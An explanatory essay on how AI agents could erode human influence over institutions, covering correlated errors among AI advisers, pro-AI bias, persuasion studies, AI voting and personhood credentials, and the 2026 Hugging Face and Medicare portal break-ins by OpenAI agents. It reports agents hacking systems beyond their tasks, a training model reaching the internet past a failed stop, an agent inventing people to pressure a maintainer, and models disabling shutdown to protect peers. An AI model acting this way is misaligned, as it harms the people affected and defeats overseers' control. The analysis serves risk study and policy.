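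Two replies in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* are relevant here. The first is that people without wages have more to fear from a single bad decision, because a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. The second is that old people's influence mostly fades once they leave work and lose touch with those in power, though this underrates the influence of their votes.

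Workers also have reasons to protect pensions. Soldiers, nurses and tax officials have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that cancelled pensions would face opposition from them as well as from pensioners. Pensions show that votes can protect people who don't work while the country still depends on people who do. No country has tested whether votes would be enough if hardly anyone worked.

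### Agents that obey their users

AI agents that faithfully served their users could warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. Davidson considers this a strong reason to doubt that everyone would lose power. He sees little reason why the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would compete until they lost control themselves, if very capable AI gave them truthful advice. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

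Kulveit replies that it matters whom the agents serve. If a government's agents serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. But he expects a ministry's agents to serve the ministry rather than the minister. If a government's agents serve the state as an institution, its officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. He compares these officials to the British king, in whose name the tax office still collects money that he can't spend.

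Another participant objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew this. The history fits a violent takeover better than a gradual loss of control. Davidson also asks why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the agents' instructions.

One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that they might notice and go ahead anyway. A leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaves everything to his AI afterwards. Once some leaders take such deals, others have to follow or fall behind. Leaders who want to cooperate may also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

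These answers show that a bad result is possible even with loyal agents, not that it is likely. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Ordinary citizens face the problem earlier, because a loyal agent can't make an employer or government need a dismissed clerk again, even though it can tell her exactly how she is losing influence.

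### Markets still answer to buyers

As long as people have most of the money, companies will try to sell them what they want. Davidson applies this to culture too. AI may write most of the songs and articles, but people will choose which ones to pay for. People who choose badly will visibly do worse, and others will copy those who do well.

Kulveit replies that culture shapes what buyers want, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. He points to people in India and Pakistan with very little money who influence political debate among far richer Americans through anonymous accounts. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* he compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can usually change what she wants by showing her something new or explaining the consequences. He also replies that AI systems with their own capital and goals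 would become buyers, so companies would cater to them too.

The discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also offers a reason for hope. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing culture, those systems' work might hold people's attention as well as the rest does, and people might prefer its message. This argument seems plausible for entertainment, where anyone can try a song and switch it off, but it is less reassuring when people can't judge what they are buying, as with medical or financial advice.

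### People may fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for treating people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out protest, political movements and conflict. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in the 1830s farm workers attacked threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's ruling party keeps a tighter hold on its economy.

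Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but resistance doesn't always succeed. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them. Workers whom agents have already replaced would have much less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments with AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. They also warn that countries that hold AI back may fall behind those that don't. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while others still depend on the cooperation of the people resisting.

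Davidson finds the slow pace reassuring because people could study the problem as it appeared and respond then. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that "gradual" may mean only a few years, and people would be losing leverage while they waited.

### What differing goals add

In this argument, the harm comes from many agents serving their own operators well, so social misalignment is enough to cause it, and no agent has to seek power. For example, a furniture company's agents cut costs, a ministry's agents process claims, and each does what its operator wants.

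Davidson nevertheless says that the convincing versions depend on misalignment or end with power in a few people's hands. He and Kulveit disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit claims that people could lose influence even if AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He agrees that the problem would disappear if "aligned" meant that AI carried out the considered wishes of all humanity.

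Agents with goals of their own would speed up the loss and make it harder to notice. Davidson describes a world in which agents don't seek power but put more than 99 per cent of the resources they handle towards their own goals. Owners use them anyway, because the remainder is still more than they could earn without the agents. An agent that reward hacks could hide the decline by producing good figures on employment or public satisfaction. A scheming agent would resist when people tried to take their jobs back.

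Davidson doubts that moderately misaligned agents would remain common for long, because companies could set millions of them to work on alignment. The agents would either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, and then the older worry about AI that seeks power would apply again. But a solution helps only if companies adopt it, and one of Kulveit's co-authors expects safer agents to perform much worse. If so, competition would favour the less safe ones.

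Misalignment also becomes more dangerous once institutions no longer need people. Even very bad governments have mostly avoided starving large parts of their population, because they depended on those people's work. The housing agent that moves families into overpriced private flats does limited damage while the city still employs caseworkers who can take over from it. If the city has dismissed them, the council may find out what is wrong with the agent's goal and still have no one else to do the work.

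## Expert advice, public debate and votes

A council that still makes its own decisions relies on expert advice, public debate and votes. In each case, it treats agreement among many people as a better guide than one person's opinion, because people mostly think and choose separately. This assumption is much weaker for AI agents, since one owner can run a thousand of them on the same weights.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

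Suppose the town with the lead pipes has to choose between replacing them and treating the water, and only one option will work. The council asks several advisers, each with a 60 per cent chance of naming the right option, and follows the majority. With three advisers, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. This rises to about 75 per cent with 11 advisers and about 98 per cent with 101.

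The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. According to his jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. For example, if 101 independent advisers each have a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority view is right about 2 per cent of the time.

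Independence matters because a majority can correct an adviser's mistake only when most of the others avoid it. If all 101 advisers are copies that make mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

### How many advisers a thousand copies are worth

Most groups of advisers share some errors but not all. A short formula gives the number of independent advisers that such a group is worth:

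effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between their errors. An r of 0 means that one adviser's mistake doesn't help predict whether another will make it, and an r of 1 means that they always go wrong together. With 1,000 copies and an r of 0.5, the effective number of advisers is 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about two.

The formula comes from asking how much the share of advisers who are right varies from one question to the next. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance when each adviser is right with probability p:

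variance = (p × (1 − p) ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The first bracket is the variance for independent advisers, and the second is the factor by which shared errors increase it. Dividing n by the second bracket gives the number of independent advisers that would produce the same variance. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the result to papers by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

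| Correlation between errors | 10 advisers count for | 1,000 advisers count for | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A group of advisers can be worth at most 1 ÷ r independent advisers, where r is the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is 0.5, a council gains almost nothing by going from ten advisers to a million. Asking one model the same question repeatedly has the same limit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts at a mathematics problem count as 2.6 independent attempts if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and reports that telling the model to use a different strategy for each attempt did not fix this.

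### How many errors language models share

The council could seek independent opinions by asking models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether such models differ by comparing the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

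Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had judged independently, only about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. An applicant whom one model underrates therefore can't rely on the next firm to rank them higher.

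In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong about once in 5,000 unanimous answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made them share more errors. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same kinds of question would be equivalent to between four and six independent judges, so human advisers aren't fully independent either. The test favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

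Newer models make fewer errors, but they are more likely to make the same ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 92 per cent of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent models. Adding weaker models raised this number, because weak and strong models tend to fail on different questions. A mixed group of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent models, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models.

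That last result shows a limit of the formula. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number describes how much independent evidence a group provides and doesn't predict how often its majority is right. A council is often better off with one excellent adviser than with a varied group of poor ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84 per cent of legal questions, while the best model alone was correct on 90.5 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but someone who didn't already know the law couldn't have told which one. The danger is that officials will treat unanimous advice as close to proof and stop checking it.

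### Errors that favour the agents

AI agents can share an error without intending to mislead anyone. If they all underestimate the cost of digging up a road, the council can compare past forecasts with the bills, find that the forecasts were a fifth too low, and correct the next one. A shared bias in the agents' own favour is harder to deal with, because it affects the decisions people make about checking or replacing the agents.

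Suppose the council asks 100 agents whether to let AI agents audit its payments. This would actually cost the town $1 million more than hiring human auditors. Every agent's estimate is biased by $3 million towards AI auditors, and each also has a random error of about $5 million in either direction. The random errors largely cancel out, so the average estimate is a saving of $2 million, give or take $500,000. With 10,000 agents the average would be even closer to $2 million, and the council would be more confident of the wrong answer. The formula for correlated advisers doesn't account for this bias, because correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together, and a constant bias does neither.

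Some evidence suggests that language models favour AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on investments, courses, careers and business ideas usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 per cent. Models also prefer text that models wrote. In earlier experiments, Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between a product description by a person and one by a model. Each of the five chose GPT-4's description at least 77 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time.

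*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the data from those experiments and found no sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models, so a rival company's model may not be a stricter judge. On products, models chose text by their own model 78.8 per cent of the time and text by other models 77.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A preference of less than about three percentage points could have gone undetected, and the models are old.

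Neither result establishes a motive, since models may have absorbed enthusiasm for AI from their training texts, and people's product descriptions may have been worse. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is closer to evidence of a goal, because every model it tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked, in some cases by deliberately making errors or disabling a shutdown. But the council's decision is equally wrong whatever causes the bias.

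The council could look for bias with the method Trabelsi and colleagues used for job titles. It could ask half its advisers about an AI auditor and the other half about a human firm with the same price and record. If the advice differed, the label would be the cause. However, a scheming agent might recognise the test, and it might give accurate advice about roads for years so that the council would trust its advice about auditors.

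### Investigators who relied on a suspect

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of this problem. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both AI safety groups), left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often managed large teams of sub-agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

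The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they say they had to defer substantially to the agents. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. The investigators noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them and weren't confident they would have noticed. Reading the records might also have made collusion with other agents more salient to the model.

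The investigators had good reason to use AI. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and 1,300 records to get through, many of them millions of tokens long. If the records averaged two million tokens, a person reading six tokens a second would need about 120,000 hours, or 60 working years, to read them all.

An independent check would have required people to read some of the records in full. A model from another company would have had no instances in the attack, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that it would still have missed many of the same things. Thirty people together could have read 13 records, a random 1 per cent, in a 40-hour week. That sample would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misdescribed record if the AI analysis had misdescribed one in five, but only a 23 per cent chance if it had misdescribed one in fifty. The investigators could also have planted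 records whose contents they already knew and counted how many the agents reported correctly.

Even perfect readers would have seen only the records that OpenAI selected. OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model behind most of the attack. They did trace 100 random messages back to their senders, which suggested that few important records were missing. But about 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, mostly as small tests. A fully independent check would have needed direct access to the original logs and to both models, more time, and reviewers who judged separately, as Törnberg proposes.

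### AI against expert persuaders

Councils and voters hear arguments from many people besides their chosen advisers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, that tested whether AI systems argue more persuasively than skilled people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how strongly they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.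 These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

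The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also had little sense of when a partner was misleading them, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to how strongly participants felt the partner had made things up.

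This suggests that the rules of a debate matter a great deal. A public hearing that gives each speaker three minutes already limits how many claims an AI-written speech can contain, but an online forum has no such limit.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

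Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to conversations between friends, to face-to-face meetings or to people who would never have agreed to take part.

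Small effects could still matter if agents can easily repeat them. The typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Ten thousand AI instances could hold that many in 15 minutes if enough people were willing to talk to them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's limited attention has always constrained mass persuasion, and they don't know whether repeated conversations would add to the effect.

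The experiments are strong evidence of what AI systems can do in text, but they provide no evidence of what the systems would argue for if left to choose, because the researchers told every system which position to defend and how. The power to persuade therefore belongs first to whoever writes the instructions, or to a developer that decides which positions its models will defend.

Models can also move a debate without being told to persuade anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes tests in which a small Google model, gemma-3-12b-it, improved people's posts on political and social topics. The edited posts leaned towards one side on every topic, usually in favour of the cause under discussion, but against it on atheism. One edited post makes little difference, but if thousands of residents have the same model polish their letters about the lead pipes,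 the council may see a shift in public opinion that no resident intended.

### Agents that pose as citizens

People usually assume that a letter or online post was written by a person, and that ten posts come from ten people. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments over several months, sometimes under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, and the forum's moderators didn't know until the researchers told them afterwards. The researchers claimed in a draft that the comments were several times as persuasive as people's, but they withdrew it from publication after protests. The case is good evidence that agents can go unnoticed in a debate, but little can be concluded from it about how many minds they change.

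People designed that deception, but the Mythos 5 agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer did so on its own initiative, apparently to finish its task. The same method could work on a town clerk, who might give in to five annoyed residents sooner than to one. There is no good public evidence yet of agents joining a political debate to advance lasting goals of their own.

### A million copies before an election

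Elections count people directly, so copying AI systems would affect them more than it would affect a debate. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks what a society should do if someone could copy an AI system billions of times and each copy had a vote.

Suppose a country gives AI agents the vote. Five million people take part in its elections, and the governing party leads by 200,000 votes. The day before the election, the owner of an agent that supports the opposition makes a million copies of it, and the opposition wins by 800,000. This needn't cost much. If each copy takes five minutes to vote online and voting lasts 24 hours, about 3,500 copies have to run at a time. If one chip can run ten instances, as in the simple estimate of how many agents existing hardware could support, the owner needs about 350 chips.

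No country lets AI agents vote, but imagining that they could shows that "one person, one vote" is fair partly because nobody can quickly produce a million new adults. Children take about 18 years to reach voting age, and they may not vote as their parents do.

The country could restrict copying, but that would also restrict work unrelated to the election, such as a firm using a million instances to process invoices. It could require agents to exist for some years before they vote, but an owner could create the copies that far in advance. It could also divide one vote among all copies of an agent, so that a million copies would each have a millionth of a vote. This would remove the incentive to copy agents for votes, but officials would have to decide what counts as a copy. If they counted all agents with the same weights as copies, nearly all of today's agents would share a handful of votes.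 If they compared memory and instructions instead, an owner could change a line in each copy and claim to have a million different agents.

The simplest rule is to give agents no vote. This seems right as long as they have no interests that a vote would protect, but it may not always be right. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that mass-produced digital minds could have very strong claims to resources and influence. They warn that ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, while meeting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They propose reforming moral norms and institutions and planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create.

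Planning matters because a society has more choices before the copies exist. It can refuse to build a million agents that want to vote, but once they exist and have a fair claim to equal treatment, every option wrongs someone. Karnofsky also asks whether people should be free to create agents that will predictably support one party. Even a strict limit on numbers would not solve this problem, because an owner could fill the whole quota with loyal supporters.

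### Influence without a vote

AI agents can affect what a government does without a vote, because many official channels are open to anyone who can write, and officials often can't tell who has written.

| Channel | What gives it influence | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Officials have to consider the arguments, and may also count them | Submit thousands of different comments under invented names |
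| Petition | The number of signatures | Sign with invented identities, or persuade real people to sign |
| Lobbying | Repeated contact, expertise and apparent support among voters | Write to every legislator, draft amendments and answer objections within minutes |

Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments long before today's AI agents. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Most of the fakes used standard wording, which made them easier to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a health care proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who read a sample couldn't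 tell them from human ones. He told the officials afterwards and withdrew them.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the rest. The legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than the human-written ones. In all these cases, people decided what to say and used software to say it more often. An agent with its own goal could use the same channels without breaking into anything.

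A flood of comments from AI agents can do harm even when officials recognise it as such. A ministry that receives a million comments has to use agents to read them, and these agents, like AI advisers, can share errors and possibly interests. The agents writing the comments and the agents reading them might even run on the same model.

### Proof of personhood

One remedy is proof of personhood, which lets someone show that they are a real person and have registered only once, ideally without revealing who they are. Steven Adler and colleagues (2024) describe a version they call personhood credentials. A government or another trusted body checks that an applicant is a person and gives them one digital credential, which they keep on a phone. When the person signs a petition, the phone uses cryptography to prove that it holds a valid credential. The petition website can reject a second signature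 from the same credential, but it doesn't receive the signer's name and can't link the signature to what they do on other websites.

This would stop the owner in the thought experiment from signing a petition a million times, but the owner could still pay people to lend their credentials to agents. At $20 each, a million signatures would cost $20 million, so the credential works mainly by making false support expensive. The credential also doesn't show who wrote a letter, since someone with a valid one can have an agent write it.

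The risk to privacy depends on who issues the credential. A body that checks passports knows who has a credential even if it can't see how they use it, and a government could later demand more information or withdraw credentials from its critics. The company behind World, formerly Worldcoin, instead scans people's irises to check that each person registers only once. Authorities in Kenya and Spain ordered it to stop collecting data, partly because people can't replace their eyes if someone misuses the scans.

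A credential can also exclude real people. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have no smartphone or can't pass a scan. In a country with 50 million adults, a system meant to keep out fake identities would shut out 500,000 real people if it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of adults.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify where the result depends on how many people take part, as in a petition that forces a parliamentary debate, as long as people can also sign on paper or at an office. They are much harder to justify for ordinary online debate, where a critic of the government or an employee reporting on an employer may need to leave no trace. Labelling AI-written messages would be less intrusive, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make such messages less persuasive.

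Governments can consult the public without requiring everyone to hold a credential. Officials can judge written comments by their arguments rather than their number, and find out what the public thinks by inviting 200 randomly chosen residents to a meeting. They then have to check 200 identities instead of 50 million, and making more copies of an agent doesn't improve its chance of being selected. The residents may still have asked an AI agent for its opinion before the meeting.

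## Whether institutions can decide in time

A meeting of 200 randomly chosen residents takes weeks to arrange, and a new law often takes years. The resulting decision is useful only if the problem hasn't changed too much by the time it takes effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon bring change much faster than people can deliberate about it.

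### A century in a decade

Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold and better models need only a tenth as much of it each year to do the same work.

Suppose AI systems one day do as much research as all human researchers combined. If the growth trends for both continued for another year, AI research effort would grow 25-fold and human research effort by about 4%, so the total would grow 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

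Thirteen times the research effort wouldn't bring thirteen times the discoveries, because some experiments, such as drug trials, would still take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, which depend less on slow experiments. Their estimate also assumes that today's trends will last until AI matches human researchers, and nobody knows whether they will.

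They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, people's thinking and talking would speed up much less, so they would have less time to respond to each change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If a parliament took three years to write, pass and begin enforcing a law on AI agents in public offices, the law would take effect after 30 years' worth of change, as if rules written for the web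 of 1995 first applied in 2025.

AI advisers could help officials read evidence and draft laws faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this help to be significant, but think human brains and fixed timetables, such as election schedules, would still slow decisions. Officials would also need time to check the advice, since many advisers running on the same model can make the same mistake.

### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

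MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a government could postpone some of its hardest decisions, but not all of them, until it has a highly capable, well-aligned AI system to help.

If AI speeds up weapons research, new biological weapons or drone swarms could appear before anyone has an AI system that can be trusted to plan a defence. A small group could also use AI to seize power before such a system exists.

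Some solutions are possible only if institutions act early. As long as no one knows which company or country will lead in AI, each has a reason to agree to share power, because it might otherwise end up with none. A clear winner would have much less reason to agree. Governments also need time to change procurement rules and other procedures that would stop them from using advanced AI when they needed it.

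MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start work now on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. An agent's advice on digital beings' rights would be hard to trust because the agent might benefit from it, and the same goes for its advice on whether to delegate decisions to it. Before a council lets an agent decide anything important, people have to judge for themselves whether its goals are good enough.

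Proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping leading models available to many users, and testing AI tools for negotiation and policy advice before a crisis. Spreading AI more widely reduces the risk that one group will control it, but also increases the number of developers that have to cooperate if they ever need to slow down.

### AI as a normal technology

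Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology affects society when people change how they work, which happens long after its invention. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around the motors.

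Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

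If this is right, institutions have time to adapt. A regulator can learn from failures in the first few hospitals before most hospitals have bought the product. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in noticing harm and recovering from it. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as audits and monitoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change, they accept that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone soon built and deployed a system with very general, human-level abilities. Both sides support transparency, audits and reporting.

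Adoption can be fast where the usual obstacles are missing. OpenAI researchers, for example, have rapidly increased their own use of AI agents. But they know the tools well and work for the company that makes them, so their experience is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or town halls would adopt agents.

How AI companies use their own agents matters for safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website in 2026 were working inside OpenAI, and no hospital or ministry had adopted them. Slow adoption gives institutions time between a product's release and its widespread use, but it can't protect outsiders from a model that causes harm during testing.

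Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Two break-ins in 2026

The Australian website was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Both cases are documented well enough to compare how long people took at each stage.

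| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July, after preparations from 8 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 10 September to the government, 24 September to the public |
| Official response | 4 September: three state lawmakers call for a safety pact. 29 September: White House accord with AI companies | September: taskforce. 10 November: government accepts 18 recommendations |
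| New binding rule | No federal law by early December | None by early December, with legislation planned for 2027 |

The Hugging Face attack was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents.

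The Medicare case took much longer. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the portal. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, Australia might never have learned of the breach, since its own systems hadn't detected it.

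OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, which is usually dated 18 June. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach after nine days. By local time, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement. For the first 83 days, the government could not deliberate because it didn't know there was anything to decide.

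Most of this delay came from missing information, not the slow human thought that concerns MacAskill and Moorhouse. Faster committees wouldn't have shortened it, but better monitoring or a duty to report might have. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised, said it was better to inform people even with partial information, and supported mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

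Australia's government accepted its review's recommendations 47 days after the public announcement. It also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines. They create no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

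### Voluntary steps and who could check them

Companies can act faster than parliaments because they don't have to pass a law first. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a serious breach, and should stop the activity if they can't.

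On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training gained limited internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). In that time, an agent writing 50 tokens a second could produce 450,000 tokens. Still, OpenAI had cut the time to discovery from a week to minutes.

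OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this incident and resumed on 1 October. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. OpenAI itself judged that the new protections were good enough.

| Step | Binding? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | No | OpenAI, from its own records |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model | No | Customers could see that it wasn't on sale, but not whether OpenAI used it internally |
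| White House accord, 29 September | No | Auditors hired by the companies, and committees of their boards |
| House Democrats ask five companies to report incidents within 48 hours | No | Congress, but only if it learns of an incident in another way |
| Illinois law on safety audits, passed in 2026 | Yes | Outside auditors |

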